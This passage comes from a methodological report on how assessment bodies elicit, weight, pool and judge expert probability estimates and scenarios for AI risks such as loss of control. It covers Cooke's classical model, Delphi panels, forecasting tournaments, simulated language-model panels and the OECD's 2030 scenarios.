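Even a perfectly calibrated expert will have some mismatch by chance, so the calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the expert's. For a perfectly calibrated expert, 2 × (number of questions) × *I* approximately follows a chi-square distribution. It has three degrees of freedom because the four shares must add up to one, so any three determine the fourth. Expert A's value is 20 × 0.075 = 1.5, and the spreadsheet formula CHISQ.DIST.RT(1.5, 3) gives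 a score of 0.68. Expert B's value is 21.1, which gives a score of about 0.0001.

The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true value to fall below the 5th percentile, which is impossible. An expert whose 90% ranges contain all ten true values, five on each side of the median, scores 0.55. Ranges that are too wide therefore also lower the score, although ten questions are barely enough to detect the problem.

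Calibration alone would reward experts who give very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which rises as an expert's distribution becomes more concentrated. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, if they know it, and usually extend it by 10% at both ends. For a percentage they can simply use 0 to 100. They then compare the expert's distribution with one that spreads the probability evenly over that range. If *r* is the share of the range that an interval covers,

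information = 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₄)

An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 divides the scale into intervals that cover 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 of its length, which gives an information score of 0.55. Answers of 40, 50 and 60 give a score of 1.15. The expert's final information score is the average over all the seed questions.

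An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information if the calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. The table adds an Expert C and assumes that A always gives ranges like 30 to 70, and B and C ranges like 40 to 60.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 45% |
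| B | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 0.0001 | 1.15 | 0.0001 | 0% |
| C | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 55% |

B's narrow ranges do not help, because calibration scores vary by factors of thousands and information scores usually vary by much less. But C overtakes A because the two are similarly calibrated and C is more precise.

The cut-off is there so that experts who want the highest long-run score can do no better than to state what they really believe (Cooke 2016, *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*). The theory does not determine where the cut-off should be. Analysts usually treat the pooled answer as if it came from another expert, score it on the seed questions, and choose the cut-off that gives it the highest score.

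This can leave very few experts with any weight. In the WHO study, two versions of the weighting tied for the best score in 109 of the 505 panels, which can happen when a single expert receives all the weight. Cooke argues that this doesn't reject the other experts, since a smaller group already captures what they know. That is a reasonable defence of the statistics, but a government that convened 12 experts might not expect the result to reflect the opinion of only one.

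The scores are also less precise than they look. Hanea and Nane (2021), *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compares two experts who give the same answers, except that four of the second expert's medians are exactly right. The first expert gets the maximum score of 0.83. The second, who has C's pattern, gets only 0.39 because of how the method counts values on a boundary. Hanea and Nane therefore treat both as well calibrated. They add that the chi-square approximation is poor with only ten questions, and recommend at least 15 for a typical study. Scores from studies with different numbers of questions are also not directly comparable. With the same proportions over 20 questions, A's score would fall from 0.68 to 0.39.

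The standard model works only for quantities, which is a more serious limitation for harms that have never happened. Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but it needs many more seed questions and few people have used it. Organisers can weight experts' estimates of how many days an AI agent would go unnoticed, but they have no comparably established way to weight estimates of the probability of human extinction.

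### Five experts and three answers

Whatever the protocol, someone has to decide how to combine the estimates, and that decision can affect the result more than any single expert's estimate. Suppose five experts put the probability of a harm at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The mean of their estimates is 10.5% and the median is 2%.

A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. Each probability divided by one minus itself gives the odds, which here are about 0.001, 0.005, 0.020, 0.111 and 0.667. The fifth root of their product is 0.0238, and converting that back into a probability gives 0.0238/1.0238, or 2.3%.

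In the earlier example of a precaution that costs 5 units, acting early was cheaper if the probability of the harm exceeded 7.7%. Ministers should act now if they use the mean of the experts' estimates, but wait if they use the median or the geometric mean of odds, even though the estimates themselves are the same.

| Pooling rule | Original answers | If the 40% becomes 20% | If the 0.1% becomes 0.001% |
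|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.5% | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% |

The mean depends heavily on the most worried expert, who contributes 8 of its 10.5 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to the lowest estimate, and a single answer of exactly zero would make it zero whatever the other experts thought. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, so it would stay at 2% even if the most worried expert had proof and moved to 100%.

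There is a good argument for both the mean and the geometric mean of odds. If one of the five experts has the right model of the harm, and nobody has any idea which, each has a one in five chance of being right and the mean is the correct probability. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently. If an incident doubles every expert's odds, their geometric mean doubles too, whether the organisers pool before or after the incident. With the mean, pooling first and then doubling the odds gives 19%, while doubling first and then pooling gives 16%.

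EFSA notes that every mathematical rule for combining experts' estimates has some undesirable implications. Organisers should choose their rule before they see the estimates, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the preferred answer. They should also publish the individual estimates. When the possible loss is very large, it makes sense to report the mean even if it is not the headline figure, because it gives real weight to the possibility that the most worried expert is right. A minister who sees from the individual estimates that one expert accounts for most of the mean can ask for that expert's reasons.

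Averaging experts' percentiles can hide their disagreement. Suppose one expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 5, 15 and 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, and another's are 40, 50 and 60. Averaging the percentiles gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5. The new median lies between 25 and 40, a range to which each expert gives a probability of less than 2%. Averaging the two probability distributions instead gives a 90% range from about 6 to 59, which reflects the disagreement much better.

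Hemming and colleagues nevertheless recommend averaging percentiles in the IDEA protocol for the time being, because it is quick and easy to explain, though they acknowledge evidence that it performs poorly. Cooke, who calls the method harmonic weighting, tested it on 33 studies. In 18 of them, the pooled ranges missed so many of the true values that a standard statistical test would reject them at the 5% level. An assessment body that can afford a statistician should average the distributions.

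Organisers who have seed questions must also choose whether to weight experts equally or by their scores on those questions. In the WHO study, equal weights gave slightly better calibration on average, while score-based weights gave narrower ranges.

### Keeping a record

At the end, the experts check the final estimates, and the organisers publish a record of the process. A complete record includes the exact questions, the seed questions and their answers, the pooling rule, everyone's reasons, and each expert's estimates from both rounds. It can name the experts without linking them to their estimates, as the WHO's did, which makes it easier for them to give answers their employers would dislike.

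Many organisers publish far less. Soares and colleagues cite a review of company submissions to the body that decides which treatments England's health service should pay for. Of 25 submissions, 23 used some form of expert judgement, but only four appraisals gave specific details of the method.

### How failures show in the results

With a full record, a reader can look for signs that the elicitation went wrong. Answers that cluster around a number in the briefing papers suggest that the experts anchored on it. Experts can also anchor on their own first answers. If hardly anyone changes an estimate after a discussion that exposed a clear mistake, the second round has added little. But experts may also keep their estimates because they heard no good reason to change them, so the reader has to check the written reasons.

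Seed questions reveal overconfidence, as they did with Expert B. In the Australian defence study, the average expert's 90% ranges contained the true value only 36% of the time. Such overconfidence is common. Hanea and Nane collected the scores of 322 experts from earlier studies and found that 73% had a calibration score below 0.05. Overconfidence is much harder to see without seed questions, but disagreement between experts sometimes reveals it. If no two of five experts' 90% ranges overlap, at least four of the ranges must miss the true value.

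A panel chosen for its views is harder to detect because the main sign is agreement, which looks like success. The reader can compare the answers of experts with different employers or disciplines, and recalculate the result without each group in turn. Leaving out the most worried of the five experts lowers the mean from 10.5% to 3.2%, so whoever chooses the experts can change the answer considerably.

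Experts can also select themselves into or out of a panel. In the WHO study, 36 of the 196 people who agreed to take part do not appear in the final analysis. Some had withdrawn estimates because they no longer felt able to answer once they understood the questions better. People who think such probabilities are meaningless for AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, have little reason to join a panel that produces them. The organisers should report who declined and why.

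If the threshold in the question was ambiguous, the answers often split into two groups with a gap between them, and the experts' written reasons describe different events. Of the five experts, the two who gave the highest probabilities might be including passive loss of control while the other three leave it out. The remedy is to rewrite the question and ask everyone again. If the gap closes, it came from the wording and not from disagreement about the risk, but if it remains, the experts probably do disagree, and pooling their answers cannot show which group is right.

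## How far elicited probabilities can be trusted

An assessment body can follow every step of an elicitation and still get uninformative probabilities. Researchers can check experts' answers to seed questions, and they can compare forecasts with outcomes once those are known, but nobody can check a probability of human extinction. Researchers can at most find out whether people who do well on checkable questions deserve more trust when they estimate that probability.

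### Tests on seed questions

Organisers using Cooke's model score the pooled answer on the seed questions, but the same questions determined the experts' weights, so the score is biased in its favour. Cross-validation removes this bias. With ten seed questions, analysts set the weights using eight and score the pooled answer on the other two, then repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the two.

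In 2017 Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke compared weighting experts by their scores with weighting them equally in 33 studies, on subjects including the hazards of Vesuvius, carp in Lake Erie and the doses at which bioterror agents make people ill. On a measure that multiplies calibration by information, score-based weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33, a margin that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 times. The improvement came from precision, as the score-based answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. An assessment body that fears false confidence more than vagueness could reasonably choose equal weights.

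This is good evidence that experts who do well on some questions will do well on similar ones, but much weaker evidence about how well they judge events without precedent. Seed questions cover quantities that somebody has measured, so an expert can answer them well by knowing what is typical in the field. For a loss of control over AI, there are no typical values to know, and the expert has to judge which theory of AI behaviour is right. Someone who knows how long companies take to notice intruders may still be bad at judging those theories.

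Ten questions are also far too few to test small probabilities. Suppose one expert gives each of ten events a 1% probability and another gives each 0.01%. Even if the first expert is right, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten happens, and then the results barely help to show which expert is right. Yet a minister deciding whether to take an expensive precaution may need to know which expert to believe.

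### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran online in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's. For each risk they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

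They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The average probability of catastrophe under business as usual was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations it stayed above 10% for five risks, and did not fall below 5% for any. These are the five risks that the experts rated most severe:

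| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The intervals measure only how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, so readers cannot use them to judge how far the average might be from the truth.

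These figures are alarming, but they rest on a broad definition of "catastrophic", which covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. US agencies value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations, which makes a million deaths about 100 times as bad as the financial threshold. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, enough to pass that threshold. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. An expert who added up losses over the five years would still count any harm that cost just over $20 billion a year as catastrophic.

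Each expert gave one probability for all these kinds of harm together, so readers cannot tell from the answers how likely the panel thought a million deaths were. The 12.8% for false information is compatible with a negligible chance that false information kills a million people.

Asking experts to divide 100 points among five outcomes may also have raised their estimates for catastrophe. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, and psychologists have found that people asked to divide probability among listed options tend towards equal shares. The two highest averages, 21.5% and 21.0%, are close to an equal share.

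An average of 10% also does not mean that the typical expert said 10%, because a few very worried experts can raise the mean. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to give to catastrophe. Their data are published, so an assessment body could calculate the medians before it quotes the means. The count of 18 is fragile too, because Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it.

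The panel was also partly self-selected. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other panellists nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. Panellists also chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Each of these steps probably favoured people who worry about AI, or about one risk in particular, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the panellists are also co-authors, and some co-authors, including Stephen Casper and Malcolm Murray, helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*, so the survey and that report are not independent sources.

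The ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the probabilities, because a tendency to worry raises the estimates for every risk and does less to change their order. When the whole panel chose its top three concerns from all 24 risks, weapons and cyberattacks came first and concentration of power second. But overreliance on AI came eighth by that measure and twentieth by severity, so the ranking also depends on what the panel is asked.

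Saeri and colleagues state that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". That description is right, but they do not quite keep to it when they compare the 10% with the levels of risk that governments tolerate in other fields and conclude that urgent action is necessary. For that comparison to work, the 10% must be roughly correct, not just what experts sincerely believe.

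If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by September 2030. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this combined probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated. The expected number of catastrophes doesn't depend on correlation, however. With 18 risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more, it is at least 2.1 of the 24 under business as usual. If none has happened by late 2030, that will be only mild evidence that the panel was too pessimistic, because correlated catastrophes can easily all fail to happen and new safeguards may have ended business as usual.

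### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Some older forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. In 2022, 169 people joined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and spent months trying to change one another's minds about threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Others were superforecasters, generalists chosen for their strong record on resolved questions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind, but they reject its results as a guide to policy.

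The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

The organisers' first check on accuracy, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend formula.

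The formulas are not much help with a harm that has never happened. The no-change formula would predict that it never will, which would be correct each year until the harm first occurred. A formula that extends a trend needs past data, and there is none. But the tournament is a good reason to look at the trend before asking anyone's opinion when a step in a risk model does have one, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

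On AI, both groups expected too little progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
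| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes are only weak evidence that the experts understood AI better, and so only a weak reason for ministers to prefer their 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected. They are therefore closer to a single observation, and any one of them favours the experts by a factor of only about two to four.

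The experts may also expect faster progress in their own fields. In climate technology, too, the domain experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did, and there it made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, which is the most important result for an assessment body. If the most accurate participants had clustered around one answer, an assessor would have had a reason to prefer it. More questions resolve in 2030 and may show a pattern, but for now the tournament gives no grounds for choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

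### The FrontierMath forecasts

In February 2026, an official assessment by Bengio and colleagues included forecasts of AI progress. It reported that experts saw a 50% chance of AI reaching 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% accuracy by 2030, on "undergraduate-level" problems from FrontierMath, a test of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The forecasts come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 339 experts every month.

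FrontierMath has four tiers, and Murphy and colleagues' experts forecast scores on the first three. Epoch AI, which runs the test, describes those three in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student, so "undergraduate-level" understates their difficulty. Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

People close to the FrontierMath test had already underestimated AI more than once. A mathematician who worked on Tier 4 recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that AI solved 2% of the problems when FrontierMath launched in December 2024. People then felt that scores would not exceed 5%, but within months they were between 10% and 25%. Epoch AI thought that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI "for decades". *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 23 of 48 Tier 4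 problems.

Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4 and solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, according to henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems in the tier that Epoch AI keeps private. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement rounds it to 98%.

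The forecasts concerned the easier tiers, so this does not strictly settle them. But a system that solves nearly all the research-level problems is very unlikely to fail a quarter of the easier ones, so AI has almost certainly passed the level forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

The revision also complicates the comparison because a score of 75% may have been out of reach on the original test, however good AI became. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. An AI that answered every sound problem correctly and got no credit for the rest would have scored about 67%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page describes the corrected version, released in June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Judging the forecasts requires knowing which version they referred to.

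One outcome above a median forecast is weak evidence of bias, since about half of outcomes should fall above the median when forecasts are well calibrated. About 23% of Murphy and colleagues' experts gave a median forecast of at least 90% by 2030, so some of them thought such a result was possible. But the forecasts for the tournament's four AI questions and for FrontierMath all missed in the same direction, which does suggest a bias. An assessment body that quotes the median should print the experts' 75th percentiles beside it, which Murphy and colleagues also collect.

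This does not show that forecasters underestimate the danger from AI, because mathematical ability is relevant only to capability, one of the three conditions for loss of control.

### The argument that these numbers should not inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI at all. Their argument has roughly six premises:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and a bare number is not a justification.
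2. A forecaster can support a probability with past cases, with a theory, or with personal judgement.
3. No past cases are similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
4. Nobody has a reliable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.
5. Personal judgement deserves trust only if it comes with a relevant track record, and nobody can have one for such an event.
6. The published estimates are probably too high.

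The first premise is about political legitimacy, and it is strongest for burdensome restrictions such as a ban on releasing AI models openly. But a government also owes the public a justification when it lets a company expose them to a risk, and the fact that nobody could calculate the risk is not a very good one.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the third and fourth premises by comparing AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen, but nothing similar is possible for AI. When Narayanan and Kapoor read tournament participants' written reasons, they found speculation instead of models. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

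Loss of control over AI has no observational record as a whole, but assessors have evidence about some of its steps. They have test results for AI capabilities and real incidents that bear on propensity. They lack evidence about the final steps, in which people try to regain control and fail, and any probability for the whole harm depends heavily on those steps.

For the fifth premise, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it exactly, while the second does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that showing the second is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody could ever detect that a forecaster habitually exaggerates small risks.

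This is too pessimistic. In their example the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only one event in 100 tests the forecaster's weakness, but testers could choose only rare events. If the forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the rule of three suggests that 1% is too high. It is harder to know whether someone who exaggerates 300 other dangers also exaggerates the one being assessed. The tournament's results support Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, since forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions did not predict their views of the long-term risks.

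Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because everyone can see who consistently predicts AI progress correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree when the forecasts concern milestones such as test scores or economic effects, and Narayanan co-authored the panel study that produced the FrontierMath forecasts. But even forecasters who predict milestones well have no track record on extinction.

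Their first argument for the sixth premise is about selection. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is a strong point, and it applies to Saeri and colleagues' panel too. They also argue that a popular scoring rule inflates estimates because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens, which leads unsure forecasters to stay near the top of the plausible range. This argument is less convincing, because someone who thinks that 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right should act on a probability of about 5%, and reporting that figure is not an exaggeration.

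Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it cannot show that the estimates are too high. They also wrote that if anyone's estimates deserve attention, it is those of forecasting experts rather than AI experts. In the later accuracy check, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters were further off on AI.

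Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Even if all their premises are true, this conclusion needs more support. In a comment on their essay, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unique events can have probabilities, and object only that these particular probabilities have too little support. A podcast episode, Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), is therefore wrong to accuse them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. The better objection is that a minister who declines to name a probability still acts on one. In the earlier example, acting early was worthwhile if the harm had a probability above 7.7%, so a minister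 who decides to wait is behaving as if the probability were lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend replacing estimates with policies that suit a range of possible risk levels and do some good on balance even if the risk is negligible. Taken literally, this excludes any precaution whose only benefit is to prevent the catastrophe, however little it costs. Englander suggests adding that policies should also help if the risk is high, which would at least make governments consider what they lose by omitting such precautions.

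A weaker version of the argument holds. When estimates differ by a factor of ten or 100, they can settle a decision only if the same choice is best across the whole range. Suppose the tournament's two medians, 3% and 0.38%, were estimates of *p* in the earlier example. Both are below the 7.7% threshold, so waiting would be the better choice under either. If the harm were ten times as large, the threshold would fall to 0.8%, which is between the two estimates. They would then not settle the decision, and the minister would have to examine the reasons behind them.

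Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that probabilities can be misunderstood by the time they reach a minister. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom from AI at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for people whose figure is about a thousand times lower. Forecasters can also misstate what their own numbers mean. The first version of Murphy and colleagues' report gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. As readers pointed out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the experts had actually predicted that 23% of panellists would describe progress as rapid in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording.

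### Panels of language models

Human panels are expensive and slow, with a three-round Delphi study typically taking three to four months, so some researchers have tried to simulate them. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces everyone in a Delphi study with a language model, which plays five experts with different professional backgrounds and the mediator who summarises their answers between rounds.

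Lorenz and Fritz tested the accuracy of the estimates against published results of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks. They hid one agent's success rate and asked the simulated panel to estimate it from the other agents' rates. For the two leading models they tried, the correlation between estimated and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 when guessing the other agents' average.

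These correlations are less impressive than they look. One of the three test sets includes finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws, and agents' success rates differ greatly between these types of task. Predicting from the type of task alone gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panel's correlation was 0.71. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the test sets, the correlations on the other two sets fell below zero. The panel evidently relied on information the model already had about particular AI systems, and it would have none about a system that nobody has built yet.

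The simulated experts were also overconfident, much like human experts. Their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test set, and Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat the ranges as calibrated. On one test set, the panel's largest errors came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel had seen, and assessors of unprecedented harms always have to estimate beyond observed cases in the same way.

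Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human elicitations using panels simulated by language models. Two were on cyberattacks and one was on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. They differed most where every panel was least certain, for example about the distant future. This agreement is only weak evidence that the simulated panels' estimates are accurate, because the models are trained on human writing and nobody has checked whether the human panels were right.

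*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tests more directly whether models can predict something new, by asking them about scientific advances that came after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 chose the right mechanism for an advance 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was right only 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". Newer models may well do better, but a model that can explain how a harm might happen may not be good at judging whether it will.

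For now, simulated panels are most useful for preparing human ones. Lorenz and Fritz found that their simulated panel consistently answered a question about a ransomware attack differently from human experts. They read the panel's reasons, saw that the question was ambiguous, reworded it and ran it again. An assessment body could use a simulated panel to find such faults before any human expert sees the questions, or to rerun a finished elicitation and see which estimates new evidence would change.

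An assessment body should not treat five experts simulated by one language model as five opinions, because they share the model's mistakes and averaging will not remove them. A language model's estimate of the probability of human extinction is also based on little besides what people have already written on the subject, including the tournament's 3% and 0.38%.

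## Building a range of scenarios

When experts' estimates differ as widely as the tournament's 3% and 0.38%, an assessment body can offer a scenario range, which is a set of distinct futures it considers plausible, without assigning them probabilities.

Scenarios are useful when experts reject one another's models of the harm and their estimates differ enough to change the decision. They also help when the outcome depends heavily on what governments do, since ministers gain little from a forecast of their own choices. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes the aim as finding a course of action that can "withstand a range of future conditions". Scenarios are a poor replacement for a probability that experts can support, so an assessment body that knows how often ransomware attacks succeed should publish that figure instead.

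### From drivers to scenarios

Building scenarios starts with a list of drivers, the forces that will shape the outcome. Scenarios should differ in the drivers that are both important and uncertain. The drivers in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* include how widely people will use AI, whether it will replace workers and how far nations will cooperate. The report combines different outcomes for its drivers into five scenarios and groups them by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

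Each combination has to be internally consistent. Suppose AI progress can be slow or fast, its use narrow or broad, and job losses low or high. That makes eight combinations. The assessor should drop the two that pair narrow use with high job losses, because AI can't replace many workers at companies that don't use it. From the other six, the assessor keeps the few that would call for different policies. CFG, a European think tank, held structured feedback sessions with independent experts, which are a good way to find contradictions the drafters missed.

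Each scenario then needs a pathway, which explains how the world gets there from today, and early indicators that the world is on that pathway. A useful indicator is more likely to appear in one scenario than in the others, and has a threshold and a date. Heavy spending on data centres is a poor indicator because it could accompany either rapid progress or a costly failure. Finally, the assessor tests each policy in every scenario, including those that the policy's supporters find implausible.

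### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

The best-known AI scenarios come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) developed four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* by reviewing the literature, extrapolating trends and interviewing nine experts, using information available up to October 2025. They assign the scenarios no probabilities and say the evidence is insufficient to rule any of them out.

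| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Pathway | Historical analogue | Software task length, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much like 2025. It does short, clearly defined tasks, sometimes invents facts, and needs detailed instructions and checking | Larger models and more training stop helping, or investment collapses, and no breakthrough comes | Airliner speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots | 4 hours |
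| Progress slows | A useful assistant that handles tasks of hours or days but struggles to learn new skills | Gains from scale shrink, investors see lower returns, and energy, data and infrastructure run short | Antibiotic discovery boomed from the 1940s to the 1960s, then slowed once researchers had made the easy finds | 2 days |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that completes month-long digital projects under general direction and partly learns on the job | Computing power and data keep growing, and developers overcome many current weaknesses | Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades | 24 days |
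| Progress accelerates | A match for people, or better, at most or all cognitive work, though robots mostly lag behind | Continued scaling combines with breakthroughs, and AI contributes more and more to AI research | DNA sequencing became cheaper at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 | Over 1 month |

The *International AI Safety Report* adopted all four, but that is not independent support, because seven of the nine experts the OECD team interviewed also worked on the Safety Report, including its lead author, Bengio.

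The analogues show that each kind of curve has occurred somewhere, but they are little evidence of how likely each one is for AI. Airliners stopped getting faster because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and that limit is much better understood than the limits on AI.

The last column uses a measure developed by METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the OpenAI incident. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the system would complete with a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, so an AI with a four-hour horizon may finish four-hour tasks in minutes. The OECD team counts 24 hours to a day, so its "2 days" means about 48 hours of work, a little over a working week, and its "24 days" means more than 14 working weeks.

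All four figures start from a horizon of 137 minutes. In "stalls" the horizon doubles once and then stops growing. In "continues" it doubles every seven months, in "slows" each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in "accelerates" each comes 10% faster. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary". Changing it to 30% would move the "accelerates" date to 2027, and changing it to 3% would move it to 2034.

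### What has happened since

The first figure was out of date before the OECD published it in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours in April. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

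That is roughly what the "progress slows" scenario projects for the middle of 2030. For November 2026, the OECD's assumptions imply a horizon of about 6 to 8 hours if progress slows, 8 to 10 if it continues and 9 to 14 if it accelerates, depending on whether the projection starts in August or October 2025. All of these are well below a working week of about 40 hours.

This doesn't necessarily mean the world is in "progress accelerates". A horizon that started at Opus 4.5's level and doubled every 129 days, METR's estimate of the trend since 2023, would have reached about 35 hours in a year without any acceleration. The 95% interval for that estimate, 104 to 158 days, excludes seven months. "Progress continues" seems to have extended the slower long-run trend when a faster one was already under way. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months. If that rate lasted, leading systems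 would reach the "progress continues" figure for mid-2030 around the start of 2028.

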